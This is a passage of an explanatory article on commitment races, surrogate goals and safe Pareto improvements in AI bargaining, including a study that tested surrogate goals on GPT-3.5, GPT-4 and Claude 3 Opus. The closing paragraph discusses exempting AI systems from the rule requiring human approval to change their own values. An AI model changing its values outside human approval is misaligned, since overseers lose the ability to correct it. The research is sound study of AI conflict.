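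Wei Dai had been thinking about the problem since 2009 and was less sure that it has a solution, even in theory. He didn't know how to turn Yudkowsky's answer for one game into a general decision theory. Yudkowsky agreed that he had only described what a solution should look like. Kokotajlo later became somewhat more hopeful, partly because people and cultures have developed defences against exploitation, and AI systems may learn them too. If most agents have such defences, a bully will mostly get into damaging fights.

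Two sides could avoid a clash if each committed to its demand only when the other hadn't made an incompatible commitment. But the Center on Long-Term Risk notes that an agent known to back down in that situation invites others to make high demands, so each side may prefer an unconditional commitment.

### Why inspect a commitment?

A commenter on Armstrong's boxed AI asked why Ann would bother checking that Bob has committed himself if she would be better off with him unable to do so.

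Suppose that if Ann doesn't look, she will refuse to pay. If Bob has bound himself to punish her, looking saves her 10, because she will pay 30 instead of losing 40. If he hasn't, looking does no harm. So whatever Bob has already done, she does at least as well by looking. But if he expects her to look, he will bind himself and take 30. If he expects her not to look, he leaves her alone, because he would lose 10 by binding himself. This is the same conflict as in Mechanical Blackmail.

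Another commenter suggested that the AI might already have committed to carrying out its threat against anyone who refused to inspect its code. The first commenter asked how he would come to believe this rather than the opposite. If he had to examine the AI to find out, he could refuse to do that too. But Ann may be able to guess whether Bob has made such a commitment without examining his code, either from his reputation or from what she knows about how people build AIs like him.

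A third commenter concluded that anyone who might want to blackmail someone should immediately and publicly commit to ignoring other people's commitments to refuse. Targets would then need to have committed to refusing even earlier, so both sides would again be competing to commit first.

Refusing to look at Bob's commitments also has a drawback, because Ann will miss his promises as well as his threats. The programs in the previous section could cooperate only because they could read or run each other's code.

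### A solution and its flaw

*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, an essay about artificial superintelligence (ASI) posted online in 2025, proposed that both sides avoid looking at each other's commitments. The essay argued that an agent's main deadline is the moment it reads the other side's commitment, so until then it can think for as long as it likes about what to demand. If neither side looks, neither can frighten the other into a bad deal, and both have a reason to choose demands that are likely to be compatible.

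They may still ask for slightly too much, so the essay proposed a way to limit the damage. Suppose each side commits to taking 51% of a pie. Each destroys anything the other gets above 49%, plus another 0.5% of the pie for every 1% by which its own share falls short of 51%. Each loss makes the side that suffers it destroy more of the other's share, but these amounts shrink, and both sides end up with 47%.

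More generally, if both sides ask for *e* percentage points more than half, each ends up with (50 − 3*e*)%. Demands of 55% leave them with 35% each, and demands of 60% leave them with 20% each. If both ask for two thirds, they destroy the whole pie. So the rule works well only if each side can guess well what the other will consider fair.

The extra destruction is meant to make greedy demands risky. Without it, someone could demand 70% in the hope that the other side had asked for only 30%. If he was wrong, he would still get whatever the other side's demand left over, which is as much as he could have got by asking for less.

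On April 13, 2025, the author gave the solution a 75% chance of working, but three days later reported a potentially fatal flaw. Suppose Ann adds an exception to her commitment, so that she will yield to an opponent who irreversibly committed to an unfair demand before realizing she would make this exception. The exception saves her from a fight, and it doesn't seem to encourage unfair demands, because it excludes anyone who was counting on it. But if all careful agents add it, the winners will again be those who commit early to unfair demands, without thinking about how anyone will respond.

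The author still thought that the rule for destroying pie might stop small disagreements from becoming disasters. Another contributor argued that refusing an unfair demand deters people from committing to such demands, even if nobody can change the commitment afterwards. The author thought this might be the better account, but was no longer confident that races end fairly.

### Giving threats a harmless target

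Ann can try to reduce the harm done when a threat fails and the threatener carries it out. One way is to adopt a surrogate goal, an extra goal that gives people something harmless to threaten. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Oesterheld proposed the idea in unpublished work in 2016, and Baumann introduced the name in 2017. Yudkowsky had a similar idea independently.

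In Baumann's example, a woman who fears being killed edits herself to care even more that no platinum sphere exactly 42.82 cm across exists. A blackmailer can now threaten to make the sphere instead of threatening to kill her. She may still give him money, but if she refuses and he carries out the threat, he only makes a harmless sphere.

Baumann chose something so rare that the new goal wouldn't distract her in everyday life. The surrogate goal also has to be separate from what she originally cared about. Preventing murders would be a bad choice, because a threat to kill her would then count twice. Baumann suggested making larger spheres worse than smaller ones, so that a blackmailer who wanted to apply more pressure would make a bigger sphere rather than add a death threat.

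Giving a surrogate goal to an AI agent is easier than giving one to a person. Suppose Ann's AI agent runs her business, and Bob threatens to spend $100 on advertisements attacking the business unless she leaves the local market. She instructs the agent to mind Bob burning $100 exactly as much as it minds him spending $100 on the advertisements, so Bob can now threaten to burn the money instead.

Suppose that leaving the market costs Ann $300 and is worth $200 to Bob, and that the advertisements would cost her $500. The agent gives in to 60% of such threats, and Bob always carries out a threat that fails.

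| | Bob threatens advertisements | Bob threatens to burn $100 |
|---|---|---|
| Agent gives in (60%) | Ann −300, Bob +200 | Ann −300, Bob +200 |
| Agent refuses (40%) | Ann −500, Bob −100 | Ann 0, Bob −100 |
| Average | Ann −380, Bob +80 | Ann −180, Bob +80 |

Ann is $200 better off on average, and Bob loses nothing. All of her gain comes from the cases where the agent refuses. She still loses $180 on average because the agent sometimes gives in, and a surrogate goal doesn't reduce that loss.

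Bob has no reason to switch, because both threats are worth the same to him. Ann could give him a reason by making the agent as afraid of his burning $99 as of his spending $100 on advertisements. That would cost her very little if Bob's costs were certain.

If Ann instead made her agent refuse every threat, Bob would lose the $80 he expects to gain, so he would have a reason to commit himself before she did, or to punish her for trying. If she gives her agent a surrogate goal, he has no reason to stop her. She also doesn't need to estimate how likely Bob is to threaten her, as she would if she wanted to pay him a fixed sum to leave her alone.

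The edited agent may not want to keep its new goal. If it really hates platinum spheres, it could protect itself from threats by adding another surrogate or by deleting the hatred. Baumann suggests making the agent care about preserving its goals. Disabling further edits would also work, but would prevent changes the agent might need for other reasons. An updateless agent may not need an edit, because it can follow a policy of treating threats to the surrogate as serious.

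### Safe Pareto improvements

A Pareto improvement makes at least one person better off and nobody worse off. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) studies players who send representatives to play for them. A change to the representatives' instructions is a safe Pareto improvement if every player is certain to do at least as well as under the original instructions, even if nobody can predict how the representatives will play.

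In one example, two countries want the same oil-rich desert. Each sends a commission that can demand the desert or give it up, with or without raising an army. If both have armies and both demand the desert, they fight and each gets −3. If only one demands it, that country gets 2 and the other gets 0. If neither does, each gets 1. A country with an army will invade one without, so by default both raise armies.

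The countries could instead tell their commissions not to raise armies, and to treat a clash between two unarmed demands as worth −3. The commissions then face the same choices and the same payoffs as before, so they should play the same way. But if both demand the desert, there is no war, and each country really gets 1.

| What the commissions do | Each country's payoff by default | With the new instructions |
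|---|---|---|
| Both demand the desert | −3, −3 | 1, 1 |
| Only the first demands it | 2, 0 | 2, 0 |
| Neither demands it | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

If both commissions choose at random in the game's symmetric equilibrium, each demands the desert a quarter of the time, so they clash in one game out of 16 on average. The new instructions then raise each country's average payoff from 0.75 to 1. The countries don't need to know these odds, because no row of the table leaves either of them worse off than before.

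Each country's new instructions must apply only if the other country gives matching ones. Otherwise, one country could send an army against an unarmed neighbour and get a payoff of 5. A surrogate goal is simpler in this respect, because only the target of the threat has to change.

The result also depends on two assumptions about the representatives. They must never choose an option if another is better for them whatever the other side does, and they must play two games the same way if the games differ only in their labels. Under these assumptions, deciding whether a game has a safe Pareto improvement is NP-complete, so no known method is fast for all large games. In *Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria*, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2025) consider a related problem, in which someone chooses the game that others will play without knowing which equilibrium those players will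 reach.

The Center on Long-Term Risk describes another possible improvement, in which both sides bargain exactly as they otherwise would, but agree to simulate a war if talks fail and abide by the result instead of fighting a real one. The losing side would need to have bound itself beforehand to accept the result, and the simulation would have to avoid creating soldiers who could suffer.

### Testing surrogate goals on language models

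In *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (April 2026), Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues tried to get language models to respond to threats to burn money the same way they respond to ordinary threats. The researchers knew of no earlier experiments on surrogate goals.

GPT-4 drafted the 101 scenarios used in the study, and the researchers checked and corrected them. In one, a fraudulent company tells a restaurant owner called David to buy an entry in its business directory. In the ordinary version, the company threatens to spend money spreading rumours about his restaurant. In the surrogate version, it threatens to burn the same amount of its own money. Each scenario also had a pointless version, such as a threat to spend the money on baking pineapple pizzas, which the model should ignore.

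In early trials, some models never gave in to any threat, which would have made the test meaningless. Even strong models often gave in to pointless threats as readily as to ordinary ones. Oesterheld and colleagues therefore wrote instructions telling the models to ignore pointless threats but to give in when the consequences of refusing would be far too severe.

They compared four methods:

- A single prompt explained surrogate goals and told the model to adopt one.
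- Fine-tuning trained the model further on examples, so that it would respond to surrogate threats as it had responded to ordinary ones.
- A three-step procedure asked the model whether a scenario contained a surrogate threat, had it rewrite any such threat as an ordinary one, and then asked for a decision in a fresh conversation that showed only the rewritten version.
- A variant of the three-step procedure used a model fine-tuned to do the rewriting.

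In the three-step procedure, the model making the decision doesn't know that the original threat was harmless, so that harmlessness can't lead it to refuse more often.

To measure success, they asked for 20 responses to each threat and estimated how often the model gave in. They compared its rate of giving in to the surrogate threat with its original rate for the ordinary one, squared the difference, and averaged over the scenarios. Chance alone produces some difference between the rates, which inflates the squared difference when there are few responses, so they subtracted an estimate of this effect. For example, if a model gave in 12 times out of 20 to one threat and 10 times out of 20 to the other, the squared difference is 0.01. The correction is about 0.026, so the estimate is −0.016. A negative estimate means that the gap is no larger than one would expect by chance.

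Fine-tuning reproduced the original responses most closely. The three-step procedure did nearly as well, and the single prompt did much worse. Fine-tuning and the three-step procedure also left responses to ordinary threats almost unchanged. Training GPT-3.5 on its own responses worked better than training it on GPT-4's, even though GPT-4 is the stronger model.

The side effects differed more. Someone who gives an agent a fear of burning money doesn't want it to campaign against an art installation that burns banknotes. Oesterheld and colleagues tested this with 1,216 scenarios in which the model could stop money from burning but nobody was making a threat. They give these approximate changes in how often the model chose to stop the burning:

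| Method | Change in behaviour |
|---|---|
| Three-step procedure | At most 1–5%, depending on the model |
| Single prompt, with written reasoning | Slightly over 5% |
| Fine-tuning | About 9% |
| Single prompt, without written reasoning | Over 10% |

The single prompt also made Claude 3 Opus much worse at standard tests of ability, apparently mostly because it refused to answer more often. The three-step procedure and fine-tuning had little or no effect on these tests. Oesterheld and colleagues favour the three-step procedure because of its milder side effects.

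The experiments used GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, and the researchers had access to fine-tuning only for GPT-3.5. The GPT versions came out in November 2023 and Claude 3 Opus in March 2024, so all three models were at least two years old when the paper appeared. GPT-3.5 also refused to rewrite many of the threats, so the three-step procedure produced usable results for only 55 of the 101 scenarios.

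The methods could easily rank differently for newer models, which may follow a single prompt much better. The experiments also left out the threatener, so although they show that an agent can respond to both kinds of threat in nearly the same way, they don't show that anyone would choose to threaten the surrogate. The models could only give in or refuse. If David could also answer the rumours with his own advertisements, it would be unclear what the matching response to burning money should be.

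### Threateners who ignore the surrogate

A threatener who doesn't believe in the surrogate goal will keep making ordinary threats. In *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals*, Baumann points out a conflict between making the goal believable and keeping it harmless. People usually infer what an agent cares about from what it does. An agent that spends money preventing platinum spheres will convince them but waste the money. If it ignores spheres until someone threatens to make one, they will have little reason to believe it cares.

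Once the agent has the goal, it also has a motive to hide it, since it doesn't want anyone to threaten it with spheres. Baumann therefore thinks it is easier to announce the change before making it. Ann could also show Bob the agent's code. The three-step procedure might be easier to check than a fine-tuned model, because Bob could read the program that passes the threat from one step to the next. He would still have to trust the model to recognize and rewrite the threat correctly.

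If Bob ignores the surrogate goal, Ann is no worse off than before, provided her agent still responds to ordinary threats as it used to. But suppose she tries to steer Bob towards the surrogate by making the agent less willing to yield to ordinary threats. If Bob hasn't noticed the surrogate, he will then carry out more of those threats, and Ann will be worse off.

Bob may also have private reasons to prefer the ordinary threat. He might get a discount on advertising, or enjoy attacking Ann's business. *Surrogate goals and private information* (2019) gives the target's benefit as *p* × *T* × *P*, where *p* is the probability that the threatener carries out the threat, *T* is the harm to the original goal, and *P* is the probability that he would prefer to carry out the surrogate threat. In Ann's example, *p* is 0.4 and *T* is $500. If there is a 70% chance that Bob prefers burning money,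 her benefit is $140 instead of $200.

Ann can raise that chance by making the surrogate threat cheaper for Bob. For example, she could make the agent fear Bob burning $80 as much as it fears him spending $100 on advertisements. But failed threats then cost him less, which strengthens his position and makes threatening her more attractive.

The problem is harder when more people are involved. Suppose Ann's relatives also don't want her to die, and each has adopted a different surrogate goal. A blackmailer who wants to pressure the whole family at once may go back to threatening Ann's life, because a threat involving a platinum sphere would frighten only her.

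### Principals who drive harder bargains

Once Ann knows that a failed threat will cost her nothing, she has a reason to make her agent tougher. Suppose she cuts the share of surrogate threats it gives in to from 60% to 30%. Bob now expects to lose $10 by threatening to burn money, because he gains $200 30% of the time and loses $100 the rest of the time. If the agent still gives in to 60% of ordinary threats, Bob will go back to threatening to run the advertisements. If Ann has made the agent tougher against those threats too, and Bob has already committed to running the advertisements if it refuses, she will lose $500 more often.

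One critic illustrated this with bandits who rob caravans. A caravan could promise to treat toy guns like real ones, so that the bandits can rob it without risking anyone's life. But if most bandits switch to toy guns, caravan owners will want their guards to resist every robbery. Bandits who expect this will keep their real guns. Another participant replied that the caravan should commit not to become more aggressive, and could build a reputation for keeping its word. The critic expected this to work in some settings, but expected aggressive owners to drive out the others in a competitive market.

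Ann could hand the whole negotiation to someone who doesn't share her interest in being tough. In the discussion of the caravan, Oesterheld suggested that both sides hire lawyers and pay them according to the altered payoffs. Ann's lawyer would lose money if Bob burned his $100, and so would have no reason to refuse more often than under an ordinary threat. Ann might still be tempted to choose a more aggressive lawyer.

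The other side also has to decide what counts as driving a harder bargain. The Center on Long-Term Risk distinguishes two standards. Participation independence requires an agent to make the same demands it would have made if the other side had refused to take part in the safe Pareto improvement. Foreknowledge independence requires it to make the same demands it would have made if it had known beforehand that the other side would refuse. An agent that demands 60% whether or not the other side takes part satisfies participation independence. But it violates foreknowledge independence if it would have demanded only 50% had it known the other side would refuse. Researchers at the center haven't settled which standard an agent needs to meet.

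Timing matters for the same reason. If an agent adopts a surrogate goal before it decides what to demand, it will be as cautious as it would be about a real threat. If it learns that failed threats will be harmless and then sets its demands before adopting the goal, it can safely make reckless demands. Surrogate goals may therefore work only if they come before any other commitments about bargaining.

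AI developers could also rule out surrogate goals by accident if, for safety, they forbid an AI to change its values without human approval. If a war between AIs then killed all humans, the surviving AI could never adopt a surrogate goal, because nobody would be left to approve it. The Center on Long-Term Risk suggests an exception for surrogate goals when the AI can't reach any humans.
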